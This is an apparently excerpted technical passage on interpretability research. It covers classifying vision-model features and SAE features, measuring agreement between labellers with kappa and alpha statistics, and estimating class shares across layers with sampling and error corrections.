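Curve detectors show how a single direction can look polysemantic. One block in InceptionV1 responds to curves at every orientation. As a curve makes a full turn, 59% of the variation in the block's response goes through one cycle, 18% goes through two, and 12% goes through three. A neuron that depends only on the two-cycle part responds equally to a curve and the same curve turned by 180 degrees. Its top patches would form two groups, upward-facing and downward-facing curves, so a labeller might call it polysemantic. Fel and colleagues use this part of the block to explain why some curve-detecting neurons respond again after half a turn.

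This changes how one might interpret Gorton's finding that an SAE split a curve neuron with two preferred orientations into a detector for each. If the block is the real unit, the neuron and the two detectors each represent part of one circle of orientations, and the split is partly a product of the SAE.

A question similar to the one about dogs and wolves arises for a block in DINOv3 that responds to both cabbages and cauliflowers. When the researchers generated images for points along a path through the block, leafy heads gradually changed into white florets. A labeller looking at images for a single direction that responds to both ends of the path would see two kinds of vegetable and could reasonably call them polysemantic, but the block suggests one concept with variation inside it.

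However, a block with several dimensions may contain unrelated features rather than a single concept. The method gives every block room for several directions, and it could put unrelated features in the same block if they often occur together. Such a block would have a stable rank above 1 despite being polysemantic. The researchers' strongest evidence that blocks recover whole concepts comes from artificial data, where blocks explained 93% to 97% of the variation in each known concept and an SAE explained about 53%. But they built these data by adding together concepts with several dimensions, which is the structure the method assumes.

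In a real model, a labeller can apply the same rule as for dogs and wolves and look for examples between the groups. If photographs of plants that look partly like cabbage and partly like cauliflower activate the middle of the block, that supports labelling it as a single concept. If the middle is empty and the photographs form two clusters, "polysemantic" is more likely to be the right label. Generated images are weaker evidence, because an algorithm that adjusts pixels to match a target may find an image for a point that no photograph produces.

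## Disagreement between labellers and how to measure it

Two careful people could look at the same images of cabbages and cauliflowers and label the feature differently, one as "object" and the other as "polysemantic", without either misreading the definitions. If this happens often, the number of features counted as polysemantic depends on who does the labelling as well as on the network. Measuring how often it happens requires having at least two people label the same features separately, then comparing their agreement with what chance alone would produce.

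### Where disagreement comes from

Labellers using the eleven-class scheme probably disagree most often because its definitions overlap. The example features in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* include ripple patterns and V shapes. Ripples, like stripes, fit both "line" and "texture", and a V, like an L-shaped corner, could be a line or a shape.

People also describe the same pictures at different levels of detail. In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), three crowd workers described each neuron after seeing the 15 images that activated it most, with the active regions highlighted. For one AlexNet neuron, they wrote "whiskers of animals and flowers", "items with many thin lines in a row" and "lines radiating out from a common nucleus". All three may be accurate, but the first suggests the label "object", while the others suggest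 "line" or "texture".

Different displays can also divide labellers, as with the corner feature that is readable from its top patches but not from whole images.

Differences in expertise also cause disagreement. Someone who has read about high-low frequency detectors will recognise one and choose "miscellaneous", while a newcomer may see no pattern. But experts can also see what they expect. A researcher who has just labelled thirty curve detectors may find a curve in the next display whether or not it matters.

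The last source is a colleague's label. A labeller who already knows that a colleague chose "texture" for the ripple feature will look for a repeating pattern and find one. If the colleague had chosen "line", the same labeller might have agreed with that instead.

Some disagreement is error. Oikarinen and colleagues chose five neurons with clear concepts, such as lizards, and had nine crowd workers judge whether each of 300 images showed the concept. About 13% of the answers were wrong. If two workers with this error rate make mistakes independently, they will agree on only about 77% of the images (0.87² + 0.13²), even though the question is clear.

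Asking labellers to label some features again a few weeks later helps separate these causes. If they contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other, the likely causes are carelessness or vague definitions. If they are consistent with themselves but not with each other, they are probably applying different rules.

### Why labels need to be independent

Cross-checking, which the 2025 team used, improves the labels but hides the initial disagreement. A team would finish with a single agreed list whether its members had first disagreed about 5% of the features or 40%, so readers can't use the final labels to measure how subjective the task was.

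The solution is to save each person's labels before any discussion. *Beyond Free-Form Generation* (2026), a survey of systems entered in language-processing competitions, is a good example, although it is not about features. One annotator coded all 593 systems, and a second independently coded 179 of them using the same written rules. The researchers calculated agreement first, then resolved the differences and used the agreed labels in their analysis. This gave them better labels and a measure of how much the two annotators had differed.

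### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Suppose two labellers, A and B, independently sort 100 features into three classes. One class, "low-level", combines line, shape, colour and texture to keep the example small. The numbers are invented.

| | B: low-level | B: object | B: polysemantic | Total for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: low-level | 40 | 3 | 2 | 45 |
| A: object | 4 | 26 | 5 | 35 |
| A: polysemantic | 3 | 6 | 11 | 20 |
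| Total for B | 47 | 35 | 18 | 100 |

The diagonal of this confusion table holds the features on which A and B agree. Raw agreement, $p_o$, is the diagonal's share of the total, (40 + 26 + 11)/100 = 0.77.

Some of this agreement would occur even if neither person looked at the pictures. If A and B assigned labels at random but kept to their usual proportions, they would both choose "low-level" for 0.45 × 0.47 of the features, and so on for the other classes. Adding these gives the chance agreement:

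$$p_e = 0.45 \times 0.47 + 0.35 \times 0.35 + 0.20 \times 0.18 = 0.37$$

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960 in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales*, is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the labellers achieve:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.77 - 0.37}{1 - 0.37} \approx 0.63$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means as much agreement as chance would produce, and a negative value means less. Cohen's kappa suits two labellers who each put every feature into exactly one class, when the classes have no natural order.

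One number for the whole scheme can hide a weak class. Specific agreement for a class $c$ divides the labels on which A and B agree by all the labels they gave to that class:

$$\text{specific agreement}_c = \frac{2n_{cc}}{n_{c\cdot} + n_{\cdot c}}$$

Here $n_{cc}$ is the number of features that both labellers put in class $c$, and $n_{c\cdot}$ and $n_{\cdot c}$ are the total numbers that A and B each put in that class. A researcher can also calculate kappa for a single class by merging all the others into one.

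| Class | Specific agreement | Kappa against all other classes |
|---|---|---|
| Low-level | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Object | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Polysemantic | 0.58 | 0.48 |

Labellers agree least on the polysemantic class. When one labeller calls a feature polysemantic, the other agrees only a little more than half the time. Readers of a study that reported only the overall kappa would have no reason to distrust its count of polysemantic features.

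The same example shows why B must not see A's labels. If B sees them and adopts A's label for 12 of the 23 disputed features, raw agreement rises to 0.89 and kappa to about 0.83, though the definitions are no clearer.

### Ordered ratings and more than two labellers

Ordinary kappa treats all disagreements as equally serious. This is reasonable for "line" and "object", but not for ratings such as "yes", "maybe" and "no", where "yes" and "maybe" are closer than "yes" and "no". Weighted kappa gives each disagreement a cost:

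$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,o_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,e_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{(k-1)^2}$$

Here $o_{ij}$ is the observed share of items that one person rates $i$ and the other rates $j$, $e_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance, and $k$ is the number of steps on the scale. With these quadratic weights and three steps, a disagreement between "yes" and "maybe" counts a quarter as much as one between "yes" and "no". Weighted kappa would suit a blind interpretability test like the 2025 team's, but not the team's eleven classes, because they have no order.

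Joseph Fleiss extended the idea to larger groups in *Measuring Nominal Scale Agreement Among Many Raters* (1971). Fleiss' kappa needs the same number of labels for every feature, but different people can supply them, which suits crowd work. For feature $i$, with $n$ labels of which $n_{ij}$ are for class $j$, agreement is the share of pairs of labels that match:

$$P_i = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_j n_{ij}(n_{ij}-1)$$

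For each feature $i$, $P_i$ is the share of labeller pairs that agree. With three labellers, it is 1 if all agree, 1/3 if only two agree and 0 if all differ. Chance agreement is found by squaring each class's share of all the labels and adding the squares. Suppose three people label ten features, and all three agree on six, two agree on three, and all differ on one. Average agreement is (6 + 3 × 1/3 + 0)/10 = 0.70. If the 30 labels are 40% low-level, 40% object and 20% polysemantic, chance agreement is 0.36, and Fleiss' kappa is (0.70 − 0.36)/(1 − 0.36), or 0.53.

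Krippendorff's alpha is the most flexible of these coefficients. Klaus Krippendorff developed it for content analysis, the systematic coding of texts and other media. It compares disagreements rather than agreements:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average distance between two labels for the same feature, and $D_e$ is the average distance between two labels drawn at random from the whole pool. If the distance is 0 for matching classes and 1 for different ones, the 100-feature table gives an alpha of 0.64, almost the same as kappa. Alpha is more useful when labels are missing, for example when four people each label a different half of the features. The calculation leaves out features with only one label and uses the rest.

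Researchers can also choose the distances. For example, the distance between "line" and "shape" could be 0.5 and the distance between "line" and "object" 1, so that confusing similar classes counts as a smaller disagreement. They need to set these numbers before seeing the labels, because otherwise they could raise alpha by assigning small distances to whichever classes the labellers confused.

If a feature can have several labels, the simplest way to measure agreement is to treat each label as a separate yes-or-no question. *Beyond Free-Form Generation* reports a kappa for each label, as well as the share of records where both annotators chose exactly the same set of labels. Its average kappas ranged from 0.852 to 0.963 across five fields, but averages can hide weaker agreement on rare labels, which had the lowest kappas within a field.

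### When one class dominates

Kappa can be low even when two people agree about almost everything. Suppose A and B each label 100 features from a late layer as "object" or "other". They both choose "object" for 90 and "other" for 2. They disagree about the remaining 8, with each choosing "object" for four of them. Raw agreement is 0.92. But each labeller chooses "object" 94% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.94² + 0.06² = 0.887, and kappa is only about 0.29.

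Two annotators in *ChildGaze* (2026), a dataset on how children work together, judged whether each of 1,418 cases was collaborative. Their raw agreement was 93%, almost the same as in the late-layer example, but their kappa was 0.86 because they used each label about half the time.

Some researchers call this the prevalence paradox, but the low kappa is informative. In the late-layer example, specific agreement is 0.96 for "object" and 0.33 for "other", so the two labellers agree reliably on the common class but poorly on the rare one. Reporting both of these figures is more useful than choosing between the raw agreement of 0.92 and the kappa of 0.29.

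The same people can therefore get very different kappas on different material. If two workers each have the 13% error rate that Oikarinen and colleagues measured, and their errors are independent, they will agree on 77% of the images however common the concept is. Their kappa will be 0.55 if the concept appears in half of the images, but only 0.19 if it appears in 5%.

Object features dominate the late layers, so kappa may be lower there even if the labellers are equally consistent throughout the network. A lower kappa does not by itself show that late features are more ambiguous.

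Combining layers can instead inflate kappa. If two labellers ignored the pictures and called every early feature "low-level" and every late feature "object", their kappa over both layers together would be 1. Real labellers look at the pictures, but they also know what to expect from each layer, and agreement that comes from shared expectations looks the same as agreement about the features. Showing labellers features from all layers in mixed order, without layer numbers, would reduce this problem, as would reporting agreement for each layer separately.

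### Cut-offs and confidence intervals

Many papers translate kappa into words using a table from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977). Values up to 0.20 count as "slight", up to 0.40 as "fair", up to 0.60 as "moderate", up to 0.80 as "substantial", and anything higher as "almost perfect". Landis and Koch acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary. Other sources use different scales. For example, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes values above 0.6 as generally acceptable and values above 0.8 as strong.

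Describing kappa in words also makes it easy to overstate agreement. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had two researchers label the same 40 SAE features of a language model, and described their agreement on one set of labels as "substantial". The kappa was 0.576, which is "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale.

How high kappa needs to be depends on the claim it supports. A kappa of 0.6 may be enough to show that colour features become much rarer with depth, since a few mistakes won't reverse a large trend, but it would not be enough to claim that 8% of one model's features are polysemantic and 11% of another's.

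A better standard for an automatic labeller is how well people agree on the same task. *On the Cultural Anachronism and Temporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) checked an automatic scoring system this way. The kappa between two people was 0.92, and the kappas between the system and each person were 0.85 and 0.84. All three values count as "almost perfect", but the system agreed with each person slightly less than the two people agreed with each other.

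Kappa also needs a confidence interval, because it comes from a sample of features. A simple approximation to its standard error for $N$ features is

$$\mathrm{SE}(\kappa) \approx \frac{1}{1-p_e}\sqrt{\frac{p_o(1-p_o)}{N}}$$

and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. For the first example, with 100 features, the interval runs from about 0.50 to 0.77. For Liu and colleagues' 40 features, the same formula gives roughly 0.38 to 0.78, or anything from "fair" to "substantial". For the late-layer example, it gives −0.18 to 0.76, so 100 features are far too few to measure agreement on such a rare class.

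The formula treats chance agreement as known and works poorly when a class is rare. The bootstrap is safer. It draws a new sample of the same size from the labelled features, with repeats allowed, recalculates kappa, and does this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. The formula is still good enough for planning. With agreement like that in the first example, an interval of ±0.10 requires about 170 features with two labels each, and ±0.05 requires nearly 700.

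A high kappa doesn't mean that the labels are correct, because labellers who see the same display can be misled in the same way. For example, two labellers could both call the InceptionV1 curve neuron with clocks in its top photographs an object detector, and both would be wrong.

### Using the confusion table to improve definitions

The confusion table shows which definitions need work. In the first example, A and B disagree about 23 features, 11 of them over whether the feature is "object" or "polysemantic", so the team should start with that boundary. It could adopt the rule suggested for dogs and wolves, which depends on how the feature responds to images between the groups. If the rule settled 8 of the 11 cases, raw agreement would rise to 0.85 and kappa to about 0.76.

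A chose "polysemantic" where B chose "object" six times, and the reverse happened five times. This near-even split suggests that both labellers find the boundary unclear. If all 11 disagreements had gone the same way, it would be more likely that A and B were following clear but different rules.

Liu and colleagues' results seem to be a case of the second kind. Their labels describe how the text that activates a feature relates to the words the feature promotes in the model's output. "Equivalent" means the two share a meaning, "Shift" means their meanings differ but are connected, and "Break" means they have no clear connection. The researchers agreed on 28 of the 40 features, which, together with the kappa of 0.576, implies a chance agreement of about 0.29.

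Two people who use three labels in the same proportions have a chance agreement of at least one third, so these two must have used them in different proportions. If the kappa covers all 40 features and follows the standard formula, the figures are possible only if one researcher chose the same label in all 12 disagreements and the other almost always chose the same alternative. They seem to have interpreted the boundary between those two labels differently, and one more sentence in the instructions might have removed most of the disagreement.

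Splitting a hard choice into simple questions may also help. *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway* (2026) studied image generators that draw things they shouldn't, and used Claude Opus 5 to sort the results into four classes. When Claude chose one of the four labels directly, its kappa with human labels was 0.46. Asking it a series of simpler questions instead raised kappa to 0.61, and revising those questions raised it to 0.68. These results come from a language model sorting generated pictures, so they may not apply to people sorting features. But the approach is easy to copy, and a team that uses it has to decide which question comes first.

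For the eleven classes, the labeller might begin such a series by asking whether the active region stays in the same place in every image. If it does, the feature is positional. If not, the labeller asks whether the region covers everything but the main object, then whether the same kind of thing could be outlined in every image, and so on. A fixed order makes labellers more consistent, but it can also lead them all to make the same mistake. For example, if the question about objects comes before the one about colour, labellers will classify a feature for green as an object feature when its top images all show apples.

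Merging two classes that labellers confuse is another way to raise agreement. This is reasonable if nothing in the study depends on the difference, but a team that merges "polysemantic" with "object" can no longer report how many features are polysemantic.

### Published agreement figures for features

Most of the available figures for vision models concern descriptions of features rather than their classes. The 2025 team published no agreement coefficient for its eleven classes, and the crowd votes used to check Network Dissection are reported as approval rates, with no correction for chance.

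*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* measured how similar its workers' descriptions were with BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meanings of two texts. Average scores ranged from 0.17 to 0.27 across seven networks. These scores are low, but they are not percentages of agreement, since two people who write "antique cars" and "carriages and old cars" would lose points for wording and still choose the same class. Agreement on classes could therefore be much higher than agreement on descriptions, although workers might disagree on both for the whisker neuron.

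A later paper, *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024), tried using these descriptions as the correct answers for testing automatic methods. It found that labelling every neuron with the word "depictions" scored better than any real method. The paper suggests that noise and disagreement between the workers may explain this, and concludes that the descriptions are unreliable for comparing methods.

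In Liu and colleagues' work on language models, the two researchers who assigned the relation labels also rated how plausible each feature's explanation was on a five-point scale. A rating of 4 or more counted as a pass. Neither researcher could see the other's ratings or the automatic scores.

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, scored features without using descriptions. Their labellers saw five short texts, four of which activated a feature, and had to pick the one that did not. The feature's score is the share of correct answers; random guessing would give 20%.

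The other two studies compare a language model with a rule or with people. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) sorted features with a rule based on three thresholds, then had a language model sort them again. *C²R* (2026) asked three people to explain features and predict their activations, and compared their results with GPT-5-mini's.

| Source | Model studied | What is compared | Agreement |
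|---|---|---|---|
| *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* | Vision | Three workers' descriptions of each neuron | BERTScore 0.17 to 0.27 |
| Liu and colleagues | Language | Two researchers' relation labels, 40 features | 70.0%, kappa 0.576 |
| Liu and colleagues | Language | The same researchers' pass-or-fail decisions | 92.5%, kappa 0.826 |
| Liu and colleagues | Language | The same researchers' five-point ratings | Weighted kappa 0.841 |
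| Paulo and Belrose | Language | Two people's scores, 40 features | Correlation 0.87 |
| *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* | Language | A language model and a threshold rule | Kappa 0.83 |
| *C²R* | Language | Three people and GPT-5-mini, 30 features | 97.3%, correlation 0.74 |

The relation labels had the lowest kappa, and they are the closest of these to a category scheme because people had to choose among several named classes. The same two people agreed much better on pass-or-fail decisions about the same features. Choosing among eleven overlapping classes is probably harder than choosing among three defined relations, so a first measurement of agreement on the vision scheme might well give a kappa below 0.6, though this is a guess from one small study of text features.

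The higher figures need some caution. The kappa of 0.83 for the threshold rule comes from equal numbers of features that passed all three thresholds and features that failed all three. This sample excludes the borderline features, which are the most likely to cause disagreement, and its equal numbers avoid the prevalence problem. The 97.3% for GPT-5-mini is raw agreement, so it could be high partly because one answer was much more common than the other.

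Correlation doesn't show whether one labeller consistently scores higher than another. If one person's scores were always 20 points higher than another's, the correlation would be 1, even though they would disagree about which features pass a fixed cut-off. Paulo and Belrose found this kind of difference between people and Claude Sonnet 3.5, with people mostly scoring features as more interpretable.

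A second language model is a cheap way to check the first one's labels, but agreement between models can't replace agreement between people. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Sol repeat the judgements of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the two models agreed on 80.4% of pass-or-fail decisions about how a feature's input relates to its output. Models trained on similar text may share mistakes, which would raise their agreement without making the labels better.

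### A labelling protocol

The following procedure would give a team usable labels and an honest measure of their subjectivity.

1. Write a codebook. For each class, it should contain a definition, a clear example and a near miss that belongs elsewhere. It should also state an order of precedence, say how broad a description should be, and specify the display and the time allowed for each feature.

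2. Run a pilot. Two or more people label about 50 features from all depths of the network, then discuss every disagreement and correct the codebook. These features don't count towards the final agreement figure.

3. Label a new random sample independently. The labellers work in different random orders and can't see the layer number or one another's choices. They save their labels before any discussion. If one person labels the whole collection, a second can label only part of it, as in *Beyond Free-Form Generation*, where the second annotator covered 30%. About 170 features may be enough for an overall kappa, but a class that makes up 3% of features would have only about five examples in such a sample. Finding 30 examples would take about 1,000 features.

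4. Make the confusion table. The team reports raw agreement, kappa or alpha with a confidence interval, and specific agreement for each class. If the sample contains extra features from rare classes, the team has to weight the results back to the true proportions before calculating overall figures.

5. Revise the definitions, starting with the pair of classes that people confused most often. If neither rewriting the definitions nor improving the display helps, the team can merge the two classes or allow features to have both labels.

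6. Test the revised codebook on a fresh sample. Agreement on the old features would be too high, because the labellers remember them and the new rules were written to settle them. The researchers behind *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway* took the same precaution by testing their revised questions on images that they had not used during development. The figure to publish is the one from the fresh sample.

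7. Resolve the remaining disagreements. A third person can decide, or the labellers can discuss each case with the evidence in front of them. For important features, a direct test, such as the one with drawn bars for lines and textures, is better than a vote. The team keeps the original labels alongside the final ones, because it will need them later to correct the class shares for labelling error.

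The last step with crowd workers is usually to combine their votes, but a simple majority can mislead when a concept is rare. Oikarinen and colleagues instead use Bayes' rule, which accounts for how common the concept is and how often workers make mistakes. Suppose a concept appears in 1% of images and workers err 13% of the time. If two of three workers say it is present, the probability that they are right is only about 6%. If all three say so, the probability is about 75%.

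## Estimating the share of features in each class

A team can estimate what share of each layer's features belongs to each class by labelling a sample of them. Published studies agree well on how these shares change with depth, but much less on how large any one class is, because the estimates depend on the counting method as well as the network.

### Published shares

In 2014, Zhou and colleagues charted the shares of their six groups in each layer of the scene network and the object network. Both networks had more units for simple elements and colours in the early layers, and more for objects and scenes in the late ones. The object network had more units for simple elements and object parts, while the scene network had more for objects and scenes. The object network's part units were most common around its fourth convolutional layer. The percentages appear only in charts and exclude units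 below the precision cut-off. The text gives one count, for the deepest convolutional stage of the scene network, where 141 of the 256 units (55%) detect objects and the other 115 do not.

The 2017 comparison by Zhou and colleagues of people's phrases with automatic labels gives exact counts for every layer of one AlexNet, probably the one trained on scenes.

| Class | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
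|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Object part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
| No approved phrase | 39 | 130 | 137 | 126 | 62 |
| All units | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |

Colour units fall from 38% of all units in the first layer to 5% in the fifth, while object units rise from 2% to 45%. As a share of only the units with an approved phrase, colour units fall from 63% to 6% and object units rise from 4% to 59%. Texture units stay between 17% and 21% of all units through the first four layers, then drop to 9% in the fifth.

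The table has no class for lines. The counts for its six classes add up to the number of approved units, so a unit described as "horizontal lines" must be in one of them, probably texture. Some of the first-layer "texture" units may therefore be classed as line detectors under the eleven-class scheme.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* also gives its class shares only in charts, one for each of its three models. The text describes a similar shift from low-level to high-level classes with depth. According to the paper, all of the annotated features will be released, which would allow exact counts.

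Dorszewski and colleagues found the same trend with automatic labels, so it appears in convolutional networks and transformers, in neurons and SAE features, and with human and machine labellers. This trend across layers does not necessarily also occur during training. When Zhou and colleagues followed the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet through training, they found no evidence that units became texture or material detectors before they became object detectors.

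### How far the studies are comparable

There are three published counts of object detectors among the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of a scene-trained AlexNet. The 2014 study implies 141 (55%), and the 2017 table gives 114 (45%), if it covers the scene network. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations*, a set of slides by Zhou, Bau and colleagues, gives 81 (32%), based on Network Dissection's automatic labels.

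Several differences in method could explain the gap. The 2014 count may include surfaces such as road, because the researchers matched the workers' themes to a database that annotates everything in a scene. The 2017 count excludes units whose phrase the raters rejected, and the automatic count excludes units that match no labelled object well enough. The networks also differ slightly, since the third network learned 365 kinds of scene and the 2014 network learned 205. Still, estimates for one layer of one design vary by 23 percentage points, so a gap of ten points between two studies is weak evidence that their networks differ.

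Comparisons within one study are safer because the method stays the same. Zhou and colleagues applied Network Dissection to networks with different training tasks, including self-supervised ones, which learn from images without human labels. The self-supervised networks had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. One of them, trained to colour greyscale pictures, had almost no colour detectors, presumably because it never received colour as input. Removing dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, also produced more texture detectors and fewer object detectors.

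The 2025 results seem to differ, because DINOv2 is also self-supervised but its shares follow much the same pattern as those of the ViT trained on labelled images. DINOv2 is far more capable than the self-supervised networks of 2017, so it may have learned more about objects in training. Another possible explanation is that the human labellers of 2025 could recognise objects that Broden doesn't include. These studies can't separate the two explanations.

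### Choosing which features to label

AlexNet's five convolutional layers have 1,376 units, so a team can label all of them. An SAE may have thousands of features in every layer, so a team has to label a sample. The 2025 paper doesn't explain how the team chose its 200 features per layer.

A random sample gives every feature in the layer the same chance of being picked. Taking the first 200 features by number is nearly as good in an ordinary TopK SAE, where the numbering is arbitrary, but not in a Matryoshka SAE, where earlier features tend to be more general than later ones. Picking features with strong activations or striking displays would probably favour the classes that are easiest to recognise.

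Some methods bias the sample less obviously. If a team picks random patches and labels the features active on them, a feature that fires on 2% of patches is 20 times as likely to enter the sample as one that fires on 0.1%. The result estimates the share of activations in each class, which may be very different from the share of features.

Dead features, which never fire, have no top images and can't belong to any class. They can make up a quarter or more of an SAE, so a team should exclude them and report how many there were. The 2025 team added a term to the training loss that encourages dead features to reconstruct whatever the active ones miss:

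$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \tfrac{1}{32}\,\lVert \epsilon - \hat{\epsilon} \rVert^2$$

Here $\epsilon = x - \hat{x}$ is the SAE's error, and $\hat{\epsilon}$ is an estimate of that error made from up to 256 dead features. The term brings some of these features back into use, so the number available for labelling depends partly on how the team trained the SAE.

Very rare features are harder to deal with, because a feature that has fired on only four images can't fill a page of ten, and the four may be near-duplicates. Leaving such features out is reasonable, but it can change the result. Suppose an SAE has 12,000 features, of which 3,000 are dead and another 3,000 are too rare to label. If 40% of the remaining 6,000 (2,400) are object features, the object share of all 9,000 live features could be anywhere from 27%, if none of the rare features are objects, to 60%, if all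 of them are. Running the model on more images would make some of the rare features common enough to label.

Each layer needs its own sample, because the class shares change so much with depth. Combining the layers then requires weights:

$$\hat{p} = \sum_{l} \frac{N_l}{N}\,\hat{p}_l$$

$N_l$ is the number of live features in layer $l$, $N$ is the total over all layers, and $\hat{p}_l$ is the share the team found in layer $l$. Suppose an early layer has 3,000 features, 10% of which are object features, and a late layer has 9,000, 70% of which are object features. The simple average is 40%, but weighting each layer by its number of features gives the correct share, 55%. Pooling 200 labels from each layer without weights would give 40%.

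### How precise a sample of 200 is

If 40 of 200 randomly chosen features are textures, the best estimate of the layer's texture share is 20%. The Wilson interval shows how far the true share could plausibly be from that:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the observed share, $n$ is the number of features in the sample, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If 20% of 200 sampled features belong to a class, the interval runs from 15% to 26%. The Wilson formula is better for rare classes than the simpler "plus or minus two standard errors", whose lower bound can fall below zero.

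A class can have members even if a random sample contains none. If 1.5% of a layer's features were positional, a random sample of 200 would miss them all about 5% of the time ($0.985^{200} \approx 0.05$). A layer with 6,000 features could therefore have up to about 90 positional features. When a sample of $n$ features contains no members of a class, the 95% upper limit on that class's share is roughly $3/n$.

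Comparing two layers is less precise than estimating one, because both shares are uncertain. Suppose 20% of the features in one layer are textures and 28% in another, with 200 labelled in each. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.20 \times 0.80}{200} + \frac{0.28 \times 0.72}{200}} \approx 0.043$$

The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.3 to 16.3 percentage points, so the two layers could have the same share. A team would need about 440 features from each layer to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference as large as the one observed.

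Some apparent differences will also be due to chance. Comparing neighbouring layers for eleven classes in three models of eleven layers each takes 330 tests. Even if no share changed from one layer to the next, about 16 of these tests would be significant at the usual 5% level. A bump in one class at one layer therefore needs to be confirmed in a second sample before anyone tries to explain it.

These limits matter little for the main trend, because 200 features per layer would clearly show a fall as large as that of AlexNet's colour units, from 38% to 5%. The AlexNet counts have no sampling error, because the researchers considered every unit, but they can still contain labelling errors.

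### Correcting for labelling errors

Mistakes in both directions partly cancel out, but rarely completely. To correct for them, a team needs to know two error rates for the class. Sensitivity is the share of the class's true members that get its label. Specificity is the share of all other features that correctly don't get it. If $p$ is the true share, the observed share $q$ should be

$$q = \text{Se}\cdot p + (1 - \text{Sp})(1 - p)$$

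The first term is the true members that the labellers found, and the second is the other features that they labelled by mistake. Solving for $p$ gives the correction:

$$p = \frac{q + \text{Sp} - 1}{\text{Se} + \text{Sp} - 1}$$

With a sensitivity of 0.7, a specificity of 0.9 and an observed share of 20%, the corrected share is 0.1/0.6, or about 17%. Of 1,000 features, about 167 are then true members of the class, and the labellers find 117 of them. They also wrongly label 83 of the other 833 as members, for a total of 200. The observed share is only three points too high even though 83 of the 200 labels are wrong, so a nearly correct share is not evidence that the individual labels are correct.

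The correction is very sensitive to specificity when a class is small. If the specificity were 0.95, the observed 20% would become 23%, and if it were 0.85, it would become 9%. Correcting also widens the interval, because the formula divides the sampling error by 0.6. The original interval of 15% to 26% becomes 8% to 27%, even if we know both error rates exactly. In this example, an observed share below 10% gives a negative estimate, which means that the error rates are wrong or that sampling error made the observed share too low.

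Kappa measures agreement rather than accuracy, so the team has to estimate the error rates from features whose class it knows with more confidence, for instance from direct tests with drawings or edited photographs. The team can compare the original labels of these features with their final classes and count the errors. The features should be a random sample, since textbook examples would make the labellers look too accurate.

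Error rates may also differ between layers. Labellers might confuse fur textures with animal parts, for example, so the specificity of "object" would be lower in a layer with many fur features. With enough data, a team can correct all eleven classes at once by using the full table of errors:

$$\mathbf{q} = M\mathbf{p}, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{p}} = M^{-1}\mathbf{q}$$

The vectors $\mathbf{q}$ and $\mathbf{p}$ list the observed and true shares, and $M_{ij}$ is the probability that a feature of class $j$ gets the label $i$. But $M$ has 121 entries, and a few hundred well-tested features aren't enough to estimate the rare ones. Correcting only one or two important classes is usually more realistic.

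### Combining machine and human labels

An automatic labeller can cover every feature in a layer, but with unknown bias. People are slower and can label only a sample. A team can use both by letting the machine label everything and using the human sample to measure the machine's bias:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (h_j - a_j)$$

For a given class, $a_i$ is 1 if the machine label for feature $i$ is that class and 0 otherwise, and $h_j$ is defined the same way for the human label of feature $j$. The first sum covers all $N$ features, and the second covers only the $n$ that people also labelled. Survey statisticians call this a difference estimator, and machine-learning researchers call a version of it prediction-powered inference.

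Suppose a machine labels 30% of a layer's 5,000 features as objects. People label a random 200 of the same features, with these results:

| | Human: object | Human: other |
|---|---|---|
| Machine: object | 50 | 14 |
| Machine: other | 6 | 130 |

In this sample, the machine labels 64 features as objects (32%) and people label 56 (28%), so the machine overestimates the share by four points. Subtracting those four points from 30% gives a combined estimate of 26%.

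The 95% interval for the combined estimate is about 22% to 30%, compared with 22% to 34% for the human labels alone. People would have to label about 410 features to get the same precision without the machine labels. The combined interval is narrower because the human and machine labels agree so often. If they disagreed on more than about a fifth of the features in this example, the simple formula would give a wider interval than the human labels alone. Giving the machine labels less weight avoids this problem.

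The method works only if the 200 features are a random sample and nobody used them to tune the automatic labeller. It also treats the human labels as correct, so any errors in them carry over to the combined estimate. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* suggests using its annotations to develop and evaluate automatic methods. Those annotations could serve as the human sample here, but only if they cover a random sample of features.

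### What to count

So far, every feature has counted once, so a layer with ten features for dogs and one for stripes would count as mostly object features, although it represents only one kind of object and one texture. The alternative is to count each distinct concept once.

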